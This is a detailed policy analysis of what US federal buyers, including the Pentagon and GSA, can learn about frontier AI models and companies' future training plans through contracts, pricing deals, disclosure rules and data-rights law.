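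Open models may also be easier to test because developers tend to disclose more about them, sometimes including the training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. The memo warns that these models may be more exposed to corrupted data and to tampering by later users. The Pentagon cannot tell from the weights how many operations the training run used or what the developer will build next. Other governments can download the weights too, so the Pentagon gets no head start.

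Congress barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models and AI from countries including China and Russia, although the secretary can allow exceptions for research and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Testers granted an exception could learn what a Chinese open-weight model can do without buying anything from its maker. But they can't inspect closed models such as ChatGPT or Gemini this way, and findings about an open model may not apply to a closed one.

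### Engineers who work with the troops

OpenAI engineers with security clearances are to work alongside military staff, and the company says that cleared safety and alignment researchers will also be involved. A soldier who thinks a model cannot read a certain form may learn from an engineer that the scan is poor or the request is badly worded. The military then learns which failures it can fix itself and which are caused by the model.

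The engineer learns what the work looks like, including the odd formats, the missing data and the refusals that hold people up. OpenAI can use those lessons to improve its products, within whatever limits the agreement and secrecy rules set. As in the tabletop exercises, an engineer may let slip something about an unreleased model, but the soldier who hears it might not tell anyone who plans defences. OpenAI and the Pentagon have published no account of what either has learned this way.

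The Pentagon also sends out its own specialists, and what they learn stays in the department. Its GenAI Task Force worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and built an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The team built another agent for the White House's World Cup task force that cut the time needed for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the team, gave the time saved but no error rates, so the figures are better evidence of the agents' speed than of their accuracy.

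### The tests the Pentagon runs

The Pentagon would not say whether it had tested the four companies' models before it made the 2025 awards. When DefenseScoop asked that summer, a defence official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping and was using "risk management practices", but declined to add anything. Shanahan thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to say that it would study the companies' own testing closely. He believed officials need both the companies' internal results and the ability to run tests themselves.

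The Pentagon has been working on its own tests since at least February 2024, when it started a pilot with Scale AI to evaluate models for defence and national security. The pilot was meant to produce benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with a common method of scoring, but no scores from it appear to be public. The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes the Pentagon's evaluations as ad hoc and led by vendors, and says the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks. The memo proposes that the military test models before awarding a contract, red-team them before deployment and store the results centrally.

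In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy gave CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning whether a model answers truthfully without ideological "tuning". These benchmarks might reveal a political slant or a tendency to invent facts, but not whether the model can find software flaws. CDAO does not appear to have published any scores from them.

The same strategy tells officials to eliminate "blockers" that slow experimentation and fielding, and it lists test and evaluation among them. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". He wanted feedback from operators "within days not years", which could help because people doing real work may find failures that a laboratory test would miss. But operators mostly notice failures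 that interrupt the job. A wrong answer that looks right may go unreported, and a soldier writing travel orders has no reason to check whether the chatbot can help somebody design a weapon.

The Pentagon is short of people to check its AI. GAO found that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

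GAO also questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance, and some were at an early stage, so the answers may not apply to GenAI.mil. But they suggest the Pentagon may learn little from a system after putting it into service.

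### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's strategy also directed CDAO to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". This target keeps soldiers from working with old models, but it leaves little time for testing. The 30 days start at public release, so the military can meet the target without seeing a model before other customers do.

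The target may be hard to meet. Google brought Gemini 3.1 Pro to GenAI.mil in late April 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026). Outside evaluators had tested a public preview in March, so the Pentagon was probably close to the limit or past it.

### What Congress wants assessed

Congress has ordered a more systematic but slower approach. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act, requires the Pentagon to set up a team under the head of CDAO by 1 June 2026. The team must write a standard framework for assessing models by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

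The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and a schedule for validating models. It must also let the Pentagon use assessments by other agencies, which could keep it from repeating CAISI's work.

Another required element is documentation of how developers built their models, and Congress let the team decide how much to ask for. If the team asks for details of training data, computing power and security, suppliers might have to disclose part of what the Biden rules covered. If it asks only for a short description of the product, officials will learn little about the training run.

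A major system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or the department's other functions, and affect an information system whose failure or compromise would be serious. GenAI.mil easily has enough users and would probably qualify. Systems used only for research or testing do not count until the military deploys them. An assessment would therefore normally cover a model already in use, possibly one its maker had since replaced.

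The same act separately requires intelligence agencies to track the safety, effectiveness and lawfulness of the AI they buy or build, and requires the intelligence community to set testing standards according to risk, as Lawfare explains. These duties could give the government more evidence about models on classified systems, although the public may see none of it.

### How early the knowledge comes

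A company might finish training a model in January, test it for three months and put it on sale in early May. If the Pentagon meets its target, military users would get the model by early June. They may soon know more than anyone else outside the company about how it handles military work, but they would start about five months after the company's own staff could first use it. By then the company may be training a successor, and the military could not learn that from its logs.

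The military could learn how a model behaves before its release by buying from a supplier that has no public model yet. Reflection had none when it signed in May 2026, and eWeek suggested that the Pentagon might receive private early test versions. Neither Reflection nor the Pentagon has confirmed this. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, already had products to sell when they signed.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, another provision of the same act, created the nearest official channel for learning about company plans, the AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It can use what the military learns from running the models to describe the trend so far, but it would still have to ask a company when its next training run will start.

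## What do the civilian government-wide purchasing deals reveal?

The Pentagon negotiated its own agreements with AI companies, but civilian agencies can order from a shared list. The General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian purchasing agency, negotiates prices and terms with a supplier, and other agencies buy on those terms. An agency can get a frontier model this way for as little as 42 cents. It also gets documents, some describing how the company trained the model. But GSA did not mention briefings on future models or notice of training runs when it announced the deals.

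### From the purchasing schedule to OneGov

In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The schedule is a set of standing contracts that let federal, state and local governments order without negotiating from scratch. GSA then cut the price to almost nothing through OneGov, its programme of government-wide deals with technology suppliers. Agencies still order through the schedule but pay the OneGov price.

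OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, according to GSA. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for the same price, and GSA promised agencies "continuous updates as new capabilities are released". xAI charged $0.42 for 18 months of Grok, and GSA said the company would assign engineers to help agencies set it up. Google charged $0.47 and has extended its offer twice, FedScoop reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

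The current terms in the table come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a page for federal buyers that the agency updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.)

| Supplier and product | Price in 2025 | Terms now | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off metered use | December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off metered use | January 2029 |
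| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency for a year | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

GSA also lists Perplexity, an AI search company, at $0.25 per agency until March 2027. GSA announced Anthropic's old price as $1 per agency, though some news reports give it as $1 per user.

OpenAI was the first to drop the nominal fee. Since 1 October 2026, agencies have paid for ChatGPT by the token, a fragment of text the model reads or writes, at half the usual rate. They pay no platform fee and don't have to commit to any spending, according to GSA. Anthropic followed on 27 October, although the Trump administration had told agencies in February to stop using its technology.

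An agency learns a little more about its own use when billing is metered. At $1 a year, the bill was the same no matter how many people used the chatbot. With metered billing, a manager can see that one office used most of the month's tokens and ask what it used them for. The bill may still be hard to check. The analyst firm Gartner warned that suppliers do not make clear how they count and charge for tokens, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

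Unlike any single agency, suppliers can see use across the whole government. Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown roughly 20-fold in a year. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* relays both figures, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified them. GSA's own headline figure is about $1.6 billion saved through AI deals by late October. That figure presumably measures discounts from list prices, which many agencies might never have paid.

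At these prices, a single agency has little leverage, just as the Pentagon's small awards gave it little, but GSA negotiates for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. What a civilian agency learns therefore depends more on government-wide rules than on its own negotiating.

### The security review

GSA requires cloud suppliers to have an authorization from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), or to be in the process of getting one. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes FedRAMP as a common baseline for cloud security that saves each buyer from redoing the analysis.

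The FedRAMP review covers the service that stores and processes government data. Anthropic's Claude for Government, which became generally available on 30 September 2026, is authorized at FedRAMP's High level, so agencies can use it for sensitive unclassified work. In 2025, while AI companies waited for their own accreditation, they sold through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Agencies could then rely on the host's security, and the AI companies had less need to open their own systems to review. xAI's first deal offered an "upgrade path" to subscriptions in line with FedRAMP, which suggests that the basic version of Grok did not yet meet the standard. Because GSA also accepts suppliers that are still seeking authorization, an agency may start using a model before the government has finished checking the service.

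Security officials may learn something from the review about how a company protects a released model's weights, because the servers that answer requests need a copy of them. But in 2024 the Commerce Department wanted to know how companies protected weights during training. A company can train a model in one data centre and serve agencies from another. The training cluster has no reason to hold government data, so officials reviewing the service would learn little about how the company protects its next model during training.

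### What the budget office tells buyers to request

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for the executive branch, issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to write impact assessments, for which they need information from suppliers. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI and advises them to consider asking for updated disclosures when a supplier adds new AI features to a product they already have.

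In December, OMB's director issued a more specific memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It tells agencies how to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI" and requires contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to address two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that its developer should not build in partisan judgements. The rules also bind military departments. National security systems are exempt, but the memo encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

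Agencies must request at least four things from a supplier: its acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to send feedback about biased output. A system card is a developer's report on a model, its tests and its known risks. Vought notes that these cards often summarise the training process. Civilian buyers can therefore routinely ask about training, although the answer is usually a document the company wrote for the public. The card may describe dangerous abilities that testers found before release, but the buyer reads about them after the model goes on sale.

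If an agency needs more, it may ask about:

- training choices that affected how factual the model's answers are;
- system prompts, including instructions for dealing with incomplete or disputed information;
- the kinds of output that filters block;
- any training or development outside the United States, with the activity and the country;
- changes the company made to comply with another government's rules;
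- the results of its tests for bias, and how it ran them.

The answer about filters would help an agency tell a classifier's refusals from the model's own. The question about foreign work concerns the training run itself, but the answer would reveal little about a model trained in the United States. A company that did all the work there would truthfully answer "none" whether the run took 10^25 operations or 10^27.

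Vought limited these extra requests to actions "directly relevant" to the two principles. An agency can easily justify asking how a company chose data to improve the model's grasp of history. It would struggle to connect accuracy with the number of operations used in training, the security of the training cluster or the date of the next training run. Vought also advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights, where practicable. An agency may use the disclosures more broadly when comparing offers if it announces this in the solicitation, but this does not expand what it can ask for.

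Many agencies also buy through a reseller. GSA's page directs those that want ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok to one, though some can now buy directly. A reseller can forward a system card, but it may know nothing about the training data. Vought acknowledged that what an agency learns in such cases depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

The rules do give suppliers a reason to answer accurately. Vought told agencies to treat the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. According to Tillipman, the Energy Department directed its contracting officers to insert a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" into applicable contracts and warned that violations may lead to termination. The clause also binds subcontractors at every tier.

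A main contractor may have to certify that its whole supply chain complies, and a false certification can expose it to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The contractor therefore has good reason to ask the AI developer where a model came from and to require it to report any incidents. The department may see only the certification, while the developer's answers stay in the contractor's files.

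It is unclear how strictly agencies enforce any of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". An article in Lawfare objected that the administration had imposed no repercussions and was not reassessing models despite evidence against them. If that is right, suppliers have less reason to answer carefully.

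### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

Agencies can also test AI tools directly instead of relying only on documents. In 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform where federal staff can try tools for chat, coding and summarising documents before they commit to one. It grew out of work on GSAi, GSA's in-house chatbot, which offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. USAi was free to agencies at first, but GSA now charges a platform fee and passes on the cost of use. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were on the platform by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

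On a shared platform, an agency that handles benefit claims could give three models the same hundred letters and compare their summaries. GSA may learn more than any single agency. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in 2025 that GSA would stay responsible for the infrastructure and analytics if other agencies adopted GSAi. If USAi works the same way, GSA staff can see which models agencies across the government prefer, and for what work.

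In March 2026, GSA signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, because GSA is not a testing laboratory. CAISI will help GSA and its partner agencies develop ways to measure performance, security and functionality in real work on the platform, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). CAISI will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do some of the testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*.

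The announcement promises guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments". GSA's own release makes clear that these are tests done before an agency starts using a model, although AI companies often use the phrase for tests they run before releasing one. A model could be on public sale for six months and still undergo a pre-deployment assessment at the Department of Agriculture. CAISI's voluntary tests of unreleased models are separate from this work.

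Neither agency named the models it would test or said who would receive the results. Since the work supports purchasing, the tests will probably cover models that suppliers already offer to the government, and the results will probably go to GSA and the participating agencies. The announcements do not mention publishing the results or sharing CAISI's findings on unreleased models with ordinary buyers. USAi could give civilian officials good evidence about released models, perhaps better than the Pentagon gets from usage counts, but GSA has not yet shown any.

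### GSA's contract terms

While it was building USAi, GSA also tried to write testing and disclosure into its contracts. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for the companies on its schedule. The clause would have required contractors to supply, on request, existing commercial documents on matters such as a system's decision-making logic, known biases and testing methods. It would also have required "any other information necessary" to judge the system's performance and risks. An official could have tried to use that phrase to ask about training, but the draft did not require companies to write anything new.

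The draft also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions of a model side by side for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor update. Officials could then repeat their tests and find out what had changed, which is difficult when a supplier replaces a model overnight. But the 30 days were counted back from the old model's retirement, so a company could start selling the new model to the public in May, retire the old one in August and comply without giving the government access before the public.

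Companies objected to the draft's breadth, particularly its ban on foreign AI components. The draft also gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* connected that language with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and described it as regulation by contract. Fewer refusals would have shown officials more of what a model can do, but suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have remained.

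GSA issued a revised draft on 17 June. It dropped the sweeping licence, replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American systems, and let contractors withhold trade secrets from the documents they supplied, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. A company could reasonably treat the details of a training run as trade secrets.

PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to open-weight developers were unworkable. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected strongly, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the government's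 data, not on who built the model. On that view, a company that publishes its model's weights and never handles federal data would owe the government no information.

GSA accepted much of this. It issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. The clause now covers subcontractors only if they handle government data, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The comparison below also draws on MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

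| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | A language model is a material feature of the purchase, and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The government keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Changes for the worse | Notice within seven days of finding more bias, weaker safeguards or poorer performance | Notice within seven days on similar grounds |
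| Record of the model's steps | A summary of intermediate steps, with reasons for routing a request to a particular model | A summary of the steps the system records, but no account of the model's internal reasoning |
| Accuracy and bias | The two "Unbiased AI Principles" | Reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective |
| Foreign links | No foreign AI systems or components | Preference for American systems, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |

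Both revisions kept the government's right to test models, which may be the most useful term for officials because the supplier does not choose the questions. The March draft also let the government keep its questions secret, which would stop a supplier from training a model to pass the tests.

With a seven-day notice, an agency would know to repeat its tests after a change like the one behind Grok's MechaHitler episode. But suppliers need to report only changes for the worse, and they make the initial decision about whether a change is material. If an update made a model much better at breaking into computer networks without weakening its safeguards or making its answers less accurate, the company apparently wouldn't have to report it.

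Some contractors will struggle to comply. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a company that builds another firm's model into its product may depend on that firm to tell it about changes, security incidents and foreign modifications. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that companies that had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

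The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the schedule in an update on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. On 17 November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described that step as planned, so the older deals for Gemini and Grok may not include the clause yet. OpenAI's new agreement incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions", but GSA announced the agreement before issuing the final clause and did not specify which version it meant. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its own regulations. It can rescind that deviation, and it has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

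### What an office subscription can tell an agency

A civilian agency with a cheap subscription can learn a good deal about how a released model behaves. Its staff can record the model's mistakes on their own letters and forms, compare suppliers on USAi and, where the new clause applies, run automated tests.

The agency learns how a model behaved before release only after it is released, and only if the system card describes pre-release tests. By then the model is on sale and the agency can test it directly. Civilian staff who want to know about an unreleased model would have to ask CAISI, and none of GSA's deals appears to entitle them to an answer.

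A buyer may get a summary of the training run in the card, an account of training choices that affected accuracy, and the name of any foreign country where the company did part of the work. Vought's memo gives agencies no clear reason to ask about the size of the run or the security around it. An official could still ask, and a supplier might answer, but GSA has not made answering a condition of the sale.

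The deals reveal almost nothing about the companies' plans. OpenAI's discount runs until December 2028 and covers its ChatGPT models generally, so agencies have probably secured a price for models that OpenAI has not begun to train. GSA's announcement does not cover when those models will arrive, what they will be able to do, or how much OpenAI will use its current models to build them.

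## What information can a government buyer demand by law, and whom may it tell?

A government buyer can demand the information its contract requires, plus a few things that procurement law adds. The amount varies a good deal between an office chatbot and a custom weapon, but the law always starts from the product or work the government is paying for. Officials who want information about a company's next model usually have to bargain for it, and other rules limit whom they may tell.

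### Buying on commercial terms

Agencies usually buy AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), Tillipman writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* The supplier's standard licence is the starting point for the terms. Under the FAR's *Computer software* (2026), sellers generally do not have to provide technical information that they don't customarily give the public. If a company publishes a system card, the agency can expect to get it. If the company tells no customer how many operations a training run took, the agency has no better claim to that figure than a private customer has.

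The policy on commercial software in DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, is nearly the same but makes an exception for information documenting specific modifications. If a company altered a commercial model for the military, officials could presumably ask for a record of the alteration, though not for an account of how the company trained the original. The Pentagon is also supposed to pay firm fixed prices for commercial software as far as practicable. Auditors have little reason to examine a supplier's costs when the price is fixed, so they would not normally see what the supplier spends on training.

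A contracting officer can ask for broader rights than the standard licence gives, as Lawfare notes, but the supplier has to agree and may want more money. The officer also needs a waiver to add terms that conflict with customary commercial practice. *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), by the law firm Venable, raised this point about GSA's draft clause of March 2026. That clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

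Agencies that order from GSA's schedule have even less room to negotiate, because they inherit GSA's terms and can change little. An agency that adds an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, to office software it already licenses also has little room, because it would have to reopen the whole software deal to get different terms for the AI.

The software rule may not apply to every AI service, because a customer who uses a chatbot through the cloud never receives a copy of the software. This probably makes little difference in practice, since an agency buying the service under Part 12 still starts with the supplier's terms.

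James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that Part 12 is poorly suited to making suppliers disclose training data, weights or audit logs. Their example is SweetREX, a tool built mainly on Google's Gemini, which Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. An agency that changes a rule must be able to show that it relied on lawful reasons, which Goodwin and Salem think it cannot do without some information about how the developer trained the model. Their argument gives the housing department a reason to ask what went into a model already in use, but not when Google will train the next one.

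### Negotiated contracts

Part 15 of the FAR gives officials the most freedom within ordinary procurement. They can negotiate over transparency and data rights, and could in principle require notice of a planned training run. But the process is slow, and Tillipman observes that agencies often avoid it for fast-moving AI purchases. Auditors can usually examine a supplier's contract records, such as costs, but have no general right to inspect research the company funds with its own money.

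The Pentagon's rights to use the technical documents or custom software a contractor delivers depend mainly on who paid to develop them. *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the main categories of rights.

| Who paid for the development | Usual rights | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited | Use the material for any purpose and give it to anyone |
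| Both | Government purpose | Share it with other contractors for government work |
| The company | Limited (documents) or restricted (software) | Use it mainly inside the government |

The parties can negotiate different rights. PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Reviews Technical Data Rights Paperwork* reports that a supplier must mark material it wants to restrict and be ready to justify the restriction in writing. It puts the paperwork at about 703,000 hours a year for some 46,500 businesses.

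The Pentagon has been rewriting its purchasing rules. According to Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, new versions took effect on 1 February 2026 as class deviations, which are temporary departures from the published regulations, and formal rulemaking is to follow. The Pentagon cannot abolish the basic scheme of data rights this way, because Congress put it in statute.

### Why the next model falls outside

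Officials can normally get a document from a company only if a contract requires the company to deliver it. Data rights then determine what officials may do with it.

GAO (2025) gives engineering drawings and technical manuals as examples of what the Pentagon needs from contractors to keep weapons working. If the Air Force orders a cargo plane and its manual, it can copy the manual for its mechanics. It has no right to drawings of a different plane the manufacturer hopes to sell ten years later, because it has neither ordered that plane nor paid for its design.

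When a model runs in the supplier's cloud, the Pentagon receives answers, but no weights or training logs to which data rights could attach. Even if a contract required the company to deliver a training log, the government would probably get only limited rights to it, because the company trained the model with its own money, usually before the sale. When the Pentagon pays a company to fine-tune a model, it has a good argument for receiving a record of that work with broad rights to use it, but the original model and its training history still belong to the company.

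By statute, the Pentagon has unlimited rights to certain data needed for "operations, maintenance, installation, and training". "Training" here means teaching people to use the equipment, so this phrase doesn't give the Pentagon a right to information about an AI model's training runs.

In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. The guidance supplements the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), from April. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, describes the guidance as a detailed strategy guide to help contracting officers avoid problems that had hampered earlier purchases of military AI.

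The guidance grew out of a long history of buying complex weapons without the rights to the data needed to repair or improve them. Trope cites a 2006 GAO report on the problems this caused with aircraft including the C-17 and the F-22. Rights to operating and maintenance data do not usually cover upgrades, so the Pentagon often had to return to the manufacturer for upgrades. AI could make this dependence worse, because a military model may need retraining as threats change, and someone has to check that the new data has not harmed its performance.

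A contracting officer who follows the guidance might secure documentation, and perhaps training data, for a model built for the military. These rights would help the Pentagon look after a system it was buying, but not learn what else the supplier planned to train. The guidance advises officers on what to negotiate for, and it places no obligation on a company that has not agreed to those terms.

Officials do not always know what to negotiate for, even with conventional weapons. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed four Air Force programmes and found that staff on three of them could not show how they had worked out what data they needed. With frontier AI, officials would also need to know enough about how companies develop models to ask useful questions.

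### Other transaction agreements

OTAs fall outside the FAR, so officials do not automatically get its standard data rights. In 2025 they could have bargained with each of the four AI suppliers for notice of any training run above a chosen size, but the published wording does not require such notice.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires access to records under any prototype agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million in total. The agreement must let the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, examine the records of any party to it and of anyone else who takes part in the work.

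The four AI awards are forty times the threshold if the $200 million ceiling counts, but they may not exceed the threshold if only committed money counts. The Pentagon committed about $2 million to each of the two awards with public figures. The test is what the agreement "provides for", so the ceiling probably counts, although a company could reply that the Pentagon has promised it only the smaller sum.

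There are also exceptions:

- A company is exempt if it signed no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly new to federal contracting in mid-2025 and might have qualified. Their GSA deals came in August, too late to count. Google, with its long record of government work, probably could not use this exception.
- If a company's only government deals in that year were cooperative agreements or other transactions, GAO can see only the types of record that those deals already opened to the government.
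- The head of the contracting office can waive the requirement in the public interest, but must tell Congress and GAO why before signing the agreement.

No public evidence settles whether the four agreements contain the clause or whether the Pentagon waived it.

If the agreement includes the clause, GAO might be able to examine more than invoices, because the statute refers to "the records of any party" and does not limit them to accounts. GAO could ask for a training schedule that a company had already written, for example, though the company would probably object that the schedule has nothing to do with the prototype. Pentagon officials could not use the clause themselves, because GAO works for Congress. The clause also covers only existing records, so GAO could not use it to make a company write a forecast. GAO's right of access ends three years after the final payment.

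Officials may have their best chance to ask for more information when a prototype is finished. If they chose the company by competition, they can then award it a production contract without another competition. A company that expects one might answer a question it refused at the start. If officials expect the production contract to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must justify it in writing and notify the congressional defence committees, which gives Congress a chance to ask questions too.

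### Resellers and integrators

Sometimes the agency has no contract with the company that trained the model. The military used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, under arrangements separate from Anthropic's agreement with CDAO. Palantir was an integrator, a company that builds other firms' products into its own. Tillipman explains that in such cases, a commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may determine their rights and restrictions. The Pentagon can enforce its contract with the integrator, but it may not have seen the integrator's agreement with the developer.

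Smaller suppliers have less information to give. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its AI from a larger provider under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. By default, the department would get whatever the seller knows and normally passes on. If the department insisted on details of the model's training, the seller could promise them but could not make the provider supply them, so it would risk breaching its contract with the department.

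### If the supplier declines to answer

Suppose an official asks a supplier how many operations its next training run will use, and the supplier replies that it does not discuss unreleased products.

| Type of purchase | Has the supplier broken a duty? | What the official can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial terms | No, unless the agency negotiated an unusual term | Try to negotiate a new term, or buy elsewhere |
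| Negotiated contract | Only if the contract requires the information | Order the supplier to comply, and record the refusal |
| OTA | Only if the agreement requires the information | Use whatever dispute procedure the parties agreed, or withhold further awards |
| Reseller or integrator | Usually not, and the developer may owe the agency nothing | Ask the intermediary to ask the developer |

A clear duty to report is most useful in a negotiated contract. The standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working and obey the contracting officer's decision while a dispute is pending, so the company would have to provide the figure even if it objected. Officials also record each contractor's past performance, and other agencies consult those records before awarding new work, so a company that refused could lose other contracts too.

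The Contract Disputes Act, which governs disputes over ordinary federal contracts, does not apply to an other transaction agreement (OTA), though the parties can write in a similar procedure. Without one, a company might be able to dispute a request for information before complying with it. If a training run is due to start in four months and the dispute takes six, officials would get the information too late for it to serve as a warning.

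An official who wants information gains little by buying from another supplier, which may also refuse to discuss unreleased products. The official would still know nothing about the first company's training run. Unless the contract requires an answer, the official has to rely on persuasion.

### Whom officials may tell

If the supplier does answer, the official holds a commercial secret that competitors and investors would value, such as the size and date of the company's next training run. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. While a company is competing for an award, procurement-ethics rules also protect its proposal, and Congress has applied those rules to prototype OTAs.

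The Pentagon can probably pass the figure to the Commerce Department if it has an official reason and the agreement does not forbid it. Limited rights, for example, generally allow use within the government. But none of the purchasing rules described here requires the Pentagon to tell Commerce, and an official who fears prosecution or wants to keep the supplier's trust may say nothing. The Pentagon could avoid much of this difficulty by getting suppliers to agree in advance that it may share information with CAISI.

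Classification is another obstacle to sharing. If the figure came up in a classified briefing, everyone who receives it may need a security clearance and a reason to know. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's training plan does not become classified just because someone tells a military official about it. But a memo that combines the plan with details of a military programme could well be classified, and Commerce staff without clearance could not read it.

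**Congress** has a stronger claim to this information than the public does. The Freedom of Information Act, the main public-records law, does not let agencies withhold information from Congress. Committees can receive trade secrets and classified material, and they can issue subpoenas if the Pentagon refuses. But they have to suspect that the information exists before they can ask for it. The Pentagon has no general duty to send them every forecast it gets from a supplier, and it does not always volunteer even basic facts, as Senator Warren's complaint about the classified-network deals illustrates.

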